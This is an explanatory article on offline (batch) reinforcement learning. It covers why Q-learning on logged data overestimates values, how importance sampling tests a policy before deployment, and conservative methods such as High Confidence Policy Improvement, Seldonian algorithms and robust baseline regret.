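# Offline reinforcement learning, safe policy improvement and conservatism

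## Learning from recorded data, and why the direct approach fails

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behavior, often millions of times. In the offline version, the program produces a new decision rule from the record and cannot try it out until someone puts it into service. Many papers use the older name, batch reinforcement learning.

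The approach appeals most where trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that new papers still cite for the definition of the problem, gives medicine as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient and would not let a half-trained one do so, but hospitals already hold years of treatment histories. The approach also appeals where a bad update would do harm for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear, and software that runs on many separate devices and that nobody can patch quickly.

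### The decision problem and its notation

Suppose a heating controller in an office building reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour and picks one of ten burner settings. The operator has a log of several winters and wants a better controller, but doesn't want to leave the tenants cold while experimenting to find one.

The usual formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s (here the temperatures and the hour), actions a (the ten settings), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward r for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the example, the reward is minus the sum of the fuel cost and a penalty for cold rooms. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

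A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it for an episode, say one day, produces a return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the usual goal is a policy with the highest expected return. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty hours away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward under π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterward. Whoever knows the Q-values of the best policy, written Q*, can act well by choosing the action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

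Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure. It takes one transition (s, a, r, s′) at a time and moves its current estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′. This step, called the Bellman update, uses one estimate to correct another, which is known as bootstrapping. A table can hold the Q-values for a small problem, but large problems typically use a neural network to estimate them.

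A log is a set of such transitions. The behavior policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, which could be a thermostat program, a caretaker or both in turn. The baseline policy is the one now in use, and a replacement must perform at least as well. It is usually the behavior policy too, unless the operator changed the program after the log was recorded. The target policy is the candidate that the operator wants to evaluate or deploy.

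The Bellman update does not depend on which policy chose action a, so Q-learning seems well suited to the offline setting. The direct approach is to run the updates on the logged data until the values settle, then deploy the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state.

### What a log offers beyond imitation

A simpler way to use the log is imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state and needs no rewards. This is sensible when the log comes from an expert, but copying a mediocre caretaker produces a mediocre controller. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to tell good decisions from bad, and it can combine parts of different episodes. If one caretaker preheated the building well and another saved fuel at night, the new policy can do both, even though no recorded day contains both. Levine and colleagues give the example of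 a cooking robot that has made soup with onions and meat, and soup with carrots and cucumbers, and could learn from these how to make soup with onions and carrots.

To improve on the recorded behavior, a new policy must depart from it. The policy then meets states and actions in different proportions from those in its training data, which is called distribution shift. This problem affects even imitation learning. Levine and colleagues restate a known result for a learner that is given the optimal action for every recorded state and errs on a fraction ε of such states. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate no longer holds. If the learner can also gather labels in the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For a day of 24 hourly steps and an error rate of 1%, the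 two terms are 5.76 and 0.24.

### How a maximum turns noise into optimism

Suppose that on some cold morning all ten burner settings have the same true value, 0, and that each estimate has independent noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the Bellman update uses the largest of the ten. A single estimate exceeds 1.5 only about 7% of the time, while at least one of the ten does about half the time. If F is the cumulative distribution function of one estimate and f is its density, the largest of the ten has density 10 F(v)⁹ f(v) and a mean of about 1.54, so the update overestimates the morning's value by about 1.54 on average.

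Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces calculations by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who gave it that name. In these calculations, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. These figures assume equal true values, which is the worst case. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment drops from 0.85 to 0.22, because the option that looks best is more often the best. It is also smaller when the errors rise and fall together.

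The maximum of the estimated values can be too high even when the errors are not independent, whatever their source. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proved that if m actions have equal true values and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have mean square C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this bound is one third. The paper adds that overestimation does harm when it is uneven, since raising every value by the same amount would not change the ranking of actions.

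The error then spreads backward in time, because the inflated value of the cold morning enters the update for the hour before it, which in turn enters the update for the hour before that, and so on. Suppose a chain of states are all truly worth 0, each of the ten actions leads to the same next state, and every estimate adds fresh noise of the same kind. With γ = 0.95, the last state looks worth 1.54, the one before it 1.54 + 0.95 × 1.54 ≈ 3.0, and the one before that 4.4. Further back, the estimates approach 1.54/(1 − γ), or about 31. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that the error of a Q-value after a round of updates is at most the new error of that round plus γ times the largest expected error among the actions available at the next state.

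An online learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them. If a controller overrates burner setting 9, it will use that setting, the rooms will overheat, and the next updates will lower the setting's estimated value. Optimism can even help online, because it leads the learner to try actions it knows little about. When the controller learns only from a fixed log, it never tries setting 9, so the overestimate remains and continues to inflate the values of earlier states.

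### Actions outside the data

The example so far gave every action equally noisy estimates, but in a real log the noise differs greatly between actions. If the caretaker never used setting 9 on a cold morning, no transition constrains its estimated value, and a neural network extrapolates that value from other inputs. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that result for state-action pairs missing from the data. Such actions are called out-of-distribution actions. The maximum is taken over them too, so it can select an unrealistically high value.

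Levine and colleagues distinguish a shift in states from a shift in actions. A shift in states does no damage until deployment, because Q-learning evaluates only recorded states during training. A shift in actions does damage during training, because the update uses the estimated value of whichever action currently looks best in the next state, whether or not that action was recorded.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of a standard algorithm, DDPG, on an identical stream of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with only one copy controlling the robot. The passive copy did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. DDPG also failed when trained on a million transitions from an expert, quickly learning to prefer actions that the expert had not taken. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained another algorithm on expert data from a simulated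 running robot. The actual returns were negative while the estimated values were large and positive, and more data of the same kind did not close the gap. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. On several Atari video games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing algorithms it tested performed worse than the policy that had produced the data.

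An obvious fix is to use separate estimates to choose the best action and to value it. Double Q-learning does this by keeping two value functions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes its neural-network version, Double DQN, as a partial remedy for the bias, but it is not enough offline. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the paired experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, and the passive learner still generally failed. They then gave the passive network the same sequence of update values that had been enough to train the active network. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained.

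They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. Their evidence suggests that the deeper cause is a flexible network extrapolating from data that rarely include alternatives to the preferred action. When the active player took more random actions, and so recorded more alternatives, the passive learner recovered a larger share of its performance. A policy that always picks the top-ranked action can fail because of a small ranking error, and inflated values are only the most visible source of such errors, so runaway optimism does not fully explain the failure.

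### Coverage and the estimated model

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that a given policy would visit. It depends on both the policy and the data, so several winters of data may cover the caretaker's habits thoroughly but a new night-time strategy hardly at all. The direct approach can work when coverage is good. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online practice improved it considerably.

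When there are few states and actions, we can work out exactly what Q-learning learns from a log. Suppose the log contains action a in state s N(s, a) times. The estimated model, also called the maximum-likelihood model, takes the fraction of those times that led to each next state s′ as its probability, and the average recorded reward as the reward. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of this model, not those of the real environment. A pair that never occurs in the log keeps its initial value. If the operator's programmer set all the initial values to zero and every real reward is negative, each untried burner setting gets a higher value than every tried one.

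State-action pairs that occur only once or twice in the data are nearly as harmful as pairs that never occur. Laroche and colleagues used a grid of 25 cells in which a move succeeds 75% of the time, slips to each side 10% of the time, and goes in the opposite direction 5% of the time. If the only recorded attempt to move down happened to go up, the estimated model contains a "down" action that always leads up. Their baseline policy took some actions so rarely that such pairs persisted even in large datasets, and the policy that was optimal in the estimated model relied on them. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, plain learning became safe, by their measure, with 100 recorded episodes.

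### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the worst runs

The measure matters because averages hid the problem. In the original grid experiment plain learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies. Laroche and colleagues found these by repeating the whole procedure 100,000 times: generate a dataset, train a policy, compute its expected return. They then reported the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst cases. For a quantity X and a fraction α, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

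CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X ]

With 100,000 runs, the 1% CVaR is the mean performance of the worst 1,000 trained policies. It estimates the performance an operator can expect if they are unlucky with their logged data.

A policy chosen from the log can do badly because the data are limited or because the environment is random. Nobody knows how the building responds to setting 9 on a cold morning until someone has tried it often enough. Laroche and colleagues call this parametric uncertainty, and more records reduce it. Even if we knew the probability of every consequence of a policy, a sudden frost could still make a day go badly, and more data would not remove that randomness.

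Chan and colleagues distinguish CVaR across training runs from CVaR across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. The grid experiment used the former, and each run's score was an expected return, which averages over the randomness between episodes. A method can therefore score very well even in its worst runs and still produce policies that occasionally do very badly in an episode.

### Three remedies

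Most offline methods respond to sparse data with caution, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. One approach leaves training unchanged and tests the finished policy on recorded data before deployment, for instance by importance sampling, which reweights old episodes according to how likely the new policy was to produce them. A second limits where the policy may depart from the baseline, as baseline bootstrapping does by keeping the baseline's choices for rarely recorded actions. The third changes the value estimates, as conservative Q-learning does by lowering them for poorly supported actions so that maximizing over the estimates no longer favors those actions. Each approach gives up some possible improvement. For methods that tie a policy to recorded actions, Choi, Cho and Hong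 note in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) that a strong tie can leave useful improvements unrealized, while a weak one can lead the policy to where the value estimates are unreliable.

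## Testing a new policy on old data before it is used

Testing a policy before deployment doesn't require changing how it is trained. The operator of the heating system can get a new controller from any algorithm, even an unreliable one, and check it before installing it. The check has to rely on the log, which records only what happened under the old controller. Researchers call estimating a target policy's expected return from another policy's data off-policy evaluation.

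An estimate of a new policy's expected return does not justify deployment on its own, because it may be too high by chance. The operator needs a lower confidence bound, a number that the true expected return exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The operator deploys the new policy if this bound is above the baseline's performance and keeps the baseline otherwise.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

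A trajectory τ is the record of one episode: its states, actions and rewards over T steps. If d is the distribution of starting states, a policy π produces a given trajectory with probability

Pr(τ | π) = d(s₁) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π(a₂ | s₂) P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) ⋯ π(a_T | s_T)

Nobody knows the transition probabilities P of the building. But they are the same whichever policy is in charge, so they cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy π by its probability under the behavior policy, written μ here:

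w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | μ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × ⋯ × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

This ratio is the importance weight. Importance sampling multiplies the return R(τ) of each recorded trajectory by its weight and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation because the probability under μ, which governs how often a trajectory appears in the log, cancels against the denominator of the weight:

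E[w(τ) R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | μ) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | μ)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) R(τ)

The last sum, over all trajectories, is the expected return of π, so the estimate is unbiased. As an example with a single decision, suppose the caretaker picked setting 3 on 80% of mornings and setting 5 on 20%, and that setting 5 earns a reward of 0.7. If a new policy always picks setting 5, the mornings with that setting get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the others get a weight of 0. The weighted average is 0.2 × 5 × 0.7 = 0.7, which is the new policy's expected return.

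This calculation uses no value function and no model of the building, so a neural network's extrapolation errors cannot affect it. It also works when the recorded observations omit part of the true state, as long as both policies choose their actions from those observations alone.

### What the estimate assumes

The derivation requires the behavior policy to have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. If the caretaker never used setting 9, no trajectory in the log can represent an episode that uses it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that a lower bound is still valid without this condition if we first rescale returns to run from 0 to 1. The missing episodes then contribute nothing to the average, as if each had earned the worst possible return. This makes the estimate too low, so a policy that relies on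 untried actions tends to fail the test. Q-learning on the same log, by contrast, might give those actions unrealistically high values.

The calculation also needs the behavior policy's action probabilities. A program that randomizes its choices can record these probabilities, but a caretaker cannot, so an analyst has to estimate them from the log. Small errors in the estimates compound over successive steps. Suppose the caretaker takes the target policy's action 60% of the time and the analyst estimates 50%. The error inflates the weight by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so after ten steps the estimated return is about six times too high.

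### Long episodes

If the target policy is deterministic, and the behavior policy takes the same action half the time in every state, a recorded episode counts only if all its actions match the target policy's. Over ten steps, an average of one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches and gets a weight of 1,024, while the rest get a weight of zero.

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest way to turn such an average into a lower bound. If n independent values lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

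true mean ≥ sample mean − M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For returns between 0 and 1, the largest weighted return is M = 1,024. With 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 12.5, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 would take about 157 million trajectories.

The inequality is loose, but the data are also thin, because only about ten of the 10,000 trajectories match the new policy and provide any information. If every matching trajectory earned the maximum return of 1, the weighted returns would have a standard deviation of about 32, and their average over 10,000 trajectories would have a standard error of 0.32. Over twenty steps, the expected number of matching trajectories falls to about 0.01. For a heating day of 24 hourly decisions, the operator would need roughly 46,000 years of daily records to expect one match.

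Policies that stay close to the recorded behavior are much easier to test. If the new policy never makes an action more than 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, the importance weight of a ten-step trajectory is at most 2.6, and the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 trajectories is 0.03. The test can therefore certify a small change to a randomized policy even when the data are almost useless for evaluating a large one.

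### A bound for rare, very large weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh derived a bound that depends much less on the largest possible weight. It starts by cutting off each weighted return Xᵢ at a threshold c, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). This can only lower the expected value, so any lower bound on the mean of the Yᵢ also holds for the true expected return. If Ȳ is the sample mean of the Yᵢ and V is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

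expected return ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term uses the spread of the actual data instead of the worst conceivable spread. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n but grows with the threshold c. A low c keeps that term small but discards real return, so the best c balances these two effects. Because c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, the paper uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

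One experiment compared four bounds using 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although values above a billion were possible.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality (uses the largest observed value) | 0.055 |
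| Empirical Bernstein inequality (uses the sample variance, without truncation) | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

Truncation cannot make up for too little data. In the ten-step example with 10,000 trajectories, the new bound stays below zero for every choice of c, even if all ten matching episodes earned the maximum return. With 100,000 trajectories and a true value of 1, the new bound would reach about 0.6, while Hoeffding's inequality would still give about −3.

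The same paper tested the bound on an advertising problem, using a simulator of website visitors trained on data from a large company's site. At each of 20 steps, the policy chose one of two classes of advertisement and received a reward of 1 if the visitor clicked. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086, a gain of about 12%. Certifying any improvement at 95% confidence took 2 million trajectories, which gave a bound of 0.077. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could realistically collect this much data, but few hospitals or buildings could.

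Statisticians can get tighter bounds by adding an assumption. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which becomes reasonable in large samples. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the log with replacement thousands of times. Both methods can exceed the permitted error rate δ. In the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) compared them with the exact bounds on artificial data that had a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. In a million trials at a permitted error rate of 5%, the exact bounds never failed, so they were much too cautious. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed slightly above 5%.

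### Ways to reduce the variance, and what they give up

The weight of a whole trajectory includes the ratios for decisions that came after a given reward and could not have affected it. Per-decision importance sampling leaves these out by multiplying the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t. In the ten-step example, half of all trajectories help estimate the first reward, but only one in 1,024 helps estimate the last. The estimate remains unbiased. The method requires the return to be a sum of rewards, and it helps little when most of the reward comes at the end.

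Thomas measured the difference in a small gridworld, with 500,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. The behavior policy chose among four moves at random, and the target policy had a true value of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the estimators in the table below averaged 0.900, but the spread of their values differed greatly. With ordinary importance sampling, about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, so an estimate from a few trajectories would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

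| Estimator | Observed range for one trajectory | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | about 0 to 68.3 | 0 to 9 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Per-decision | 0.80 to 1.60 | −1 × 10⁵⁸ to 1 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Per-decision, with rewards shifted to be nonnegative | 0.01 to 60.5 | 0 to 2 × 10⁵⁸ |

The per-decision estimator had by far the lowest variance, but it is poorly suited to computing a lower bound. The truncated bound requires values that are never negative, and this estimator can produce very large negative values when rewards are negative. Shifting the rewards fixes this but loses most of the reduction in variance.

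Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The result always lies between the smallest and largest recorded returns, even if one weight is enormous. However, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded return, which describes the behavior policy. The bias pulls the new policy's estimate toward the behavior policy's performance, but disappears as data accumulate. It matters most when the new policy is worse. In Thomas's guide to choosing a method, one question for users of the approximate bounds is whether they can accept a bound on the best behavior policy's performance in that case. An operator who wants to detect harmful policies usually cannot accept such a bound.

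Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model. For a single decision, let q(s, a) be the model's predicted reward and q(s, π) its average over the target policy's choices. The estimate from one record is

q(s, π) + [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × (r − q(s, a))

The model gives a first guess and the second term corrects it. If the model predicts 0.6 and the recorded reward is 0.7, a weight of 5 multiplies the difference of 0.1 instead of the full 0.7. The estimate is unbiased if the action probabilities are right, however bad the model is. It is also unbiased if the model is right but the probabilities are wrong, because the correction then averages to zero. For longer episodes, the estimator applies the same correction at every step, using predicted returns in place of predicted rewards.

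This helps most when analysts have to estimate the action probabilities. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a single decision between two treatments. The extra error depends on the product of the errors in the two fitted models, so it becomes negligible even if each shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/4). Over many steps, however, the weights still multiply whatever variation in the outcomes the model cannot predict, so the variance can grow exponentially with episode length.

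A model-based bootstrap interval does not use the weights, so its variance does not explode when episodes are long. The analyst resamples the logged trajectories many times, fits a model of transitions and rewards to each resample, simulates the target policy in each model and takes, say, the fifth percentile of the simulated returns as the lower bound. But the interval reflects only the differences between the fitted models, so it misses any errors they share. If every model assumes that the rooms warm in proportion to the burner setting, and the real boiler overheats them above setting 8, the interval can be narrow and wrong. Fitted Q evaluation, which estimates the target policy's value with repeated Bellman updates, has a similar weakness.

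Another family of methods replaces the product of ratios with a ratio of visit frequencies. These methods weight each recorded transition by how often the target policy would visit that state and action, divided by how often the pair occurs in the log. Under the Markov assumption, it does not matter which actions led to a cold room at six in the morning. If the burner settings did not affect later states, the deterministic policy in the earlier example would have a ratio of 2 for every matching action, however long the episode. In practice, the analyst has to estimate these ratios, usually with another fitted function whose error the confidence bound may not include. The method is also no longer justified if the recorded state omits something relevant.

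### High Confidence Policy Improvement

All these bounds apply to a policy that someone fixed before looking at the test data. An operator who wants to search thousands of policies with one log needs a further safeguard. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete procedure for this. The user chooses δ and a performance floor, normally the performance of the baseline, and the algorithm takes four steps:

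1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for one candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's expected return, using only the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

The split between training and test data is essential. If the operator ran independent tests on 100 candidates, all worse than the baseline and each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Tests on shared data are not independent, but even with two candidates the error rate can be as high as 2δ. Searching for the policy with the highest bound makes this worse, because the optimizer's curse applies to whole policies as it does to burner settings. If the operator chooses the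 candidate using only the training set, one test with error rate δ on the test set is enough.

A poor search wastes data but does not invalidate the guarantee. The algorithm uses the training set to predict the lower bound on the test set, then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass. With few trajectories, it can choose a policy that looks excellent in training but fails the test. One variant is meant to prevent this by restricting the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. At a mixing weight of one half, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture. The algorithm chooses the mixing weight by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest.

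The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a policy below the floor, but fewer than 95% of the returned policies may be good. If 1,000 operators each tested a candidate that was worse than their baseline, about 50 candidates could pass, and every policy put into service would be bad. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate if the environment changes, as it would if the office building got new windows.

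In the experiments, δ was 0.05 and the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. On mountain car, the version with the exact truncated bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found an improvement with 900, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures. The t-test version needed fewer trajectories, and the bootstrap version needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

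The next experiments tested an incremental version, which deploys each accepted policy, collects more data with it and searches again. The test environments were a 16-cell gridworld, mountain car and an advertising simulator like the one described above. With the bootstrap, the algorithm certified improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. Collecting data with better policies also helped. After 200 trajectories on mountain car, the t-test and bootstrap versions averaged between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single search with the same amount of data.

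The algorithm never accepted a bad policy in the gridworld or the advertising problem, and accepted one less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car. This evidence is weakened by the incremental version's reuse of old test trajectories in later tests. Those trajectories had already influenced which policy collected the new data, so the strict guarantee held only until the first change of policy. The advertising result is also weak evidence because it came from ten trials, and a method that failed in 5% of trials would show no failures in ten about 60% of the time.

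### Letting the user define the harm

A policy can raise the expected return and still make something else worse. For example, a heating controller may save so much fuel that its return rises even though one room is too cold every morning. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a framework in which users state separately what must not get worse. They called algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

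The user supplies one or more functions g, where g(θ) > 0 means that solution θ behaves unacceptably, and a permitted failure probability δ for each. If a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns for dataset D, the designer must ensure that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is taken over random datasets, as in High Confidence Policy Improvement, which is the special case where the only undesirable behavior is a lower return. The algorithm looks for the best solution within these limits and may return "no solution found". For reinforcement learning, the user only has to recognize a bad episode, without knowing which policies cause one. The user scores each bad episode −1 and all others 0, then requires that the average score not fall, which means that bad episodes must not become more frequent.

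Quasi-Seldonian algorithms rely on a convenient but false assumption, such as that averages are normally distributed. They can need much less data than exact Seldonian algorithms. In a synthetic test in the same paper, algorithms had to predict job applicants' ability without favoring either of two groups. The exact version needed about 300,000 records before it returned a solution more often than not, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000.

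The medical demonstration concerned insulin for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient can use a formula to calculate the dose:

dose = (current blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The two constants, CF and CR, differ between people. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can cause confusion, coma or death. The researchers used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, and simulated one adult who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. A physician's initial guess set a range for each constant, and the researchers drew each day's values at random from those ranges. The return penalized both high and low blood sugar, but the safety constraint covered only low blood sugar.

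This design avoids the product of ratios. The system draws the two constants at random once a day, so each day has one ratio instead of one per dose. The algorithm considered 27 alternatives, each a smaller region covering a quarter of the original range. On average, a quarter of the recorded days fell in any one region, and the basic estimate for that region was the average over those days. Because the alternatives were few and fixed in advance, the data did not need to be split. The algorithm divided δ among the 27 bounds for the alternatives and one upper bound for the original dosing, so that all 28 would hold at once with probability of about 95%. This approach would not work for a search over thousands of policies.

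Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after five months. It never returned a policy that increased the measure of low blood sugar. A similar algorithm without the constraint often returned such policies when data were scarce, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. After about 75 days, the unconstrained algorithm had become safe at the 95% level and the constrained one had begun to return solutions frequently, so the constraint added little delay.

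The researchers reduced the variance further by using a second simulated patient's predictions as initial estimates, as a model is used in a doubly robust estimator. The best constants for this second patient would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the first, so its predictions were no use for choosing a dose, but they still reduced the variance. Without them, harmful policies passed the test more often, but still well under 5% of the time.

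Such an algorithm limits only the harms that its user specifies, so it offers no protection against those the user did not think of. In these results, time with high blood sugar often rose because the user had not prohibited it. When Thomas and colleagues made time with high blood sugar the constraint in 32 further trials, the algorithm satisfied that constraint too. Constraining the fraction of time below a fixed glucose threshold required more data than constraining the original measure, which responded to any reading below the target and so gave more information per day.

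### Abstaining where the evidence is weak

High Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. If a candidate policy improves the heating on cold days but its effect on mild days is unclear, noise from the mild days may make it fail the test. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues instead let the policy abstain in individual cases. They study a single decision between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a person with known characteristics. The learned policy may output 0, 1 or "abstain".

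During training, an abstention is assigned the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. The algorithm uses half the training data to find the policy with the best estimated outcome and all the policies that do nearly as well. For each of these near-optimal policies, it builds a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one, because the data do not clearly show which treatment is better there. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions.

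The bonus makes learning faster. For a policy class of complexity d, and with each treatment having a probability of at least κ for everyone in the data, the shortfall from the best policy in the class is at most of order

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

if the score includes the bonus. This shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas without the bonus the general rate is only about 1/√n. The bonus appears in the denominator, so a very small one gives little benefit. Rare treatments are also costly: halving κ quadruples the bound.

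To produce a deployable policy, the algorithm replaces each abstention with the baseline's choice. It trains with several bonuses, since a larger bonus produces more abstention and a policy closer to the baseline. It then tests the resulting policies in turn on held-out data and returns the first whose lower bound on improvement over the baseline is above zero. With five bonuses and δ = 0.05, each test uses an error rate of 0.01. The bound assumes a normal distribution, so the guarantee is approximate, like that of the t-test. The bound applies directly to the difference between the two policies, so the baseline's value need not be known in advance.

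Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement and with a simpler procedure that trains one policy without abstention and tests it once. They used synthetic data with five characteristics per person and between 200 and 5,000 people. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. The simpler procedure performed better with 500 people or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain. These experiments involve a single decision, so none of the weights multiply over time. They do not show how well abstention would work in a sequence of decisions, where each one changes the states that follow.

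## Keeping the baseline's choices where data are thin

Abstention lets a policy keep the baseline's choice in individual cases, but it applies only to problems with a single decision. For sequences of decisions, one family of methods does something similar using models of the environment instead of reweighting episodes.

### The percentile criterion and the worst-case improvement

Let ρ(π, M) be the expected return of policy π if the environment behaves like model M. The operator does not know the true model M*, but the log makes some models more plausible than others. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed judging a policy by a percentile of its performance over the plausible models. For safe policy improvement, Laroche and colleagues write this percentile criterion as a condition on the new policy:

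Pr( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π_b is the baseline, ζ the permitted loss and δ the permitted probability of failure. Among the policies that meet the condition, the operator wants the one with the highest expected performance. Some forms of the criterion can be solved efficiently, but Delage and Mannor found others highly intractable.

A common simplification replaces the distribution over models with a set Ξ of admissible models. A model belongs to Ξ if, for every state and action,

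Σ over s′ of | P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) | ≤ e(s, a)

where P̂ is the estimate from the log. The allowance e(s, a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a), and statisticians can choose it so that Ξ contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum can never exceed 2, so an allowance of 2 or more rules nothing out.

An operator could use Ξ to compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) showed that this test is needlessly strict. In its example, the new policy makes a better choice in a state with well-known outcomes, and both policies then take the same action in a state with uncertain outcomes. The new policy earns 11 and the baseline 10 in the favorable model, and they earn −9 and −10 in the unfavorable one. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but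 the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it. Even the baseline would fail the test against itself, because −10 is less than 10. For the heating system, the test would compare the new controller in a drafty building with the old one in a well-insulated building, when both will run in the same building.

Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies in the same model and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

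max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

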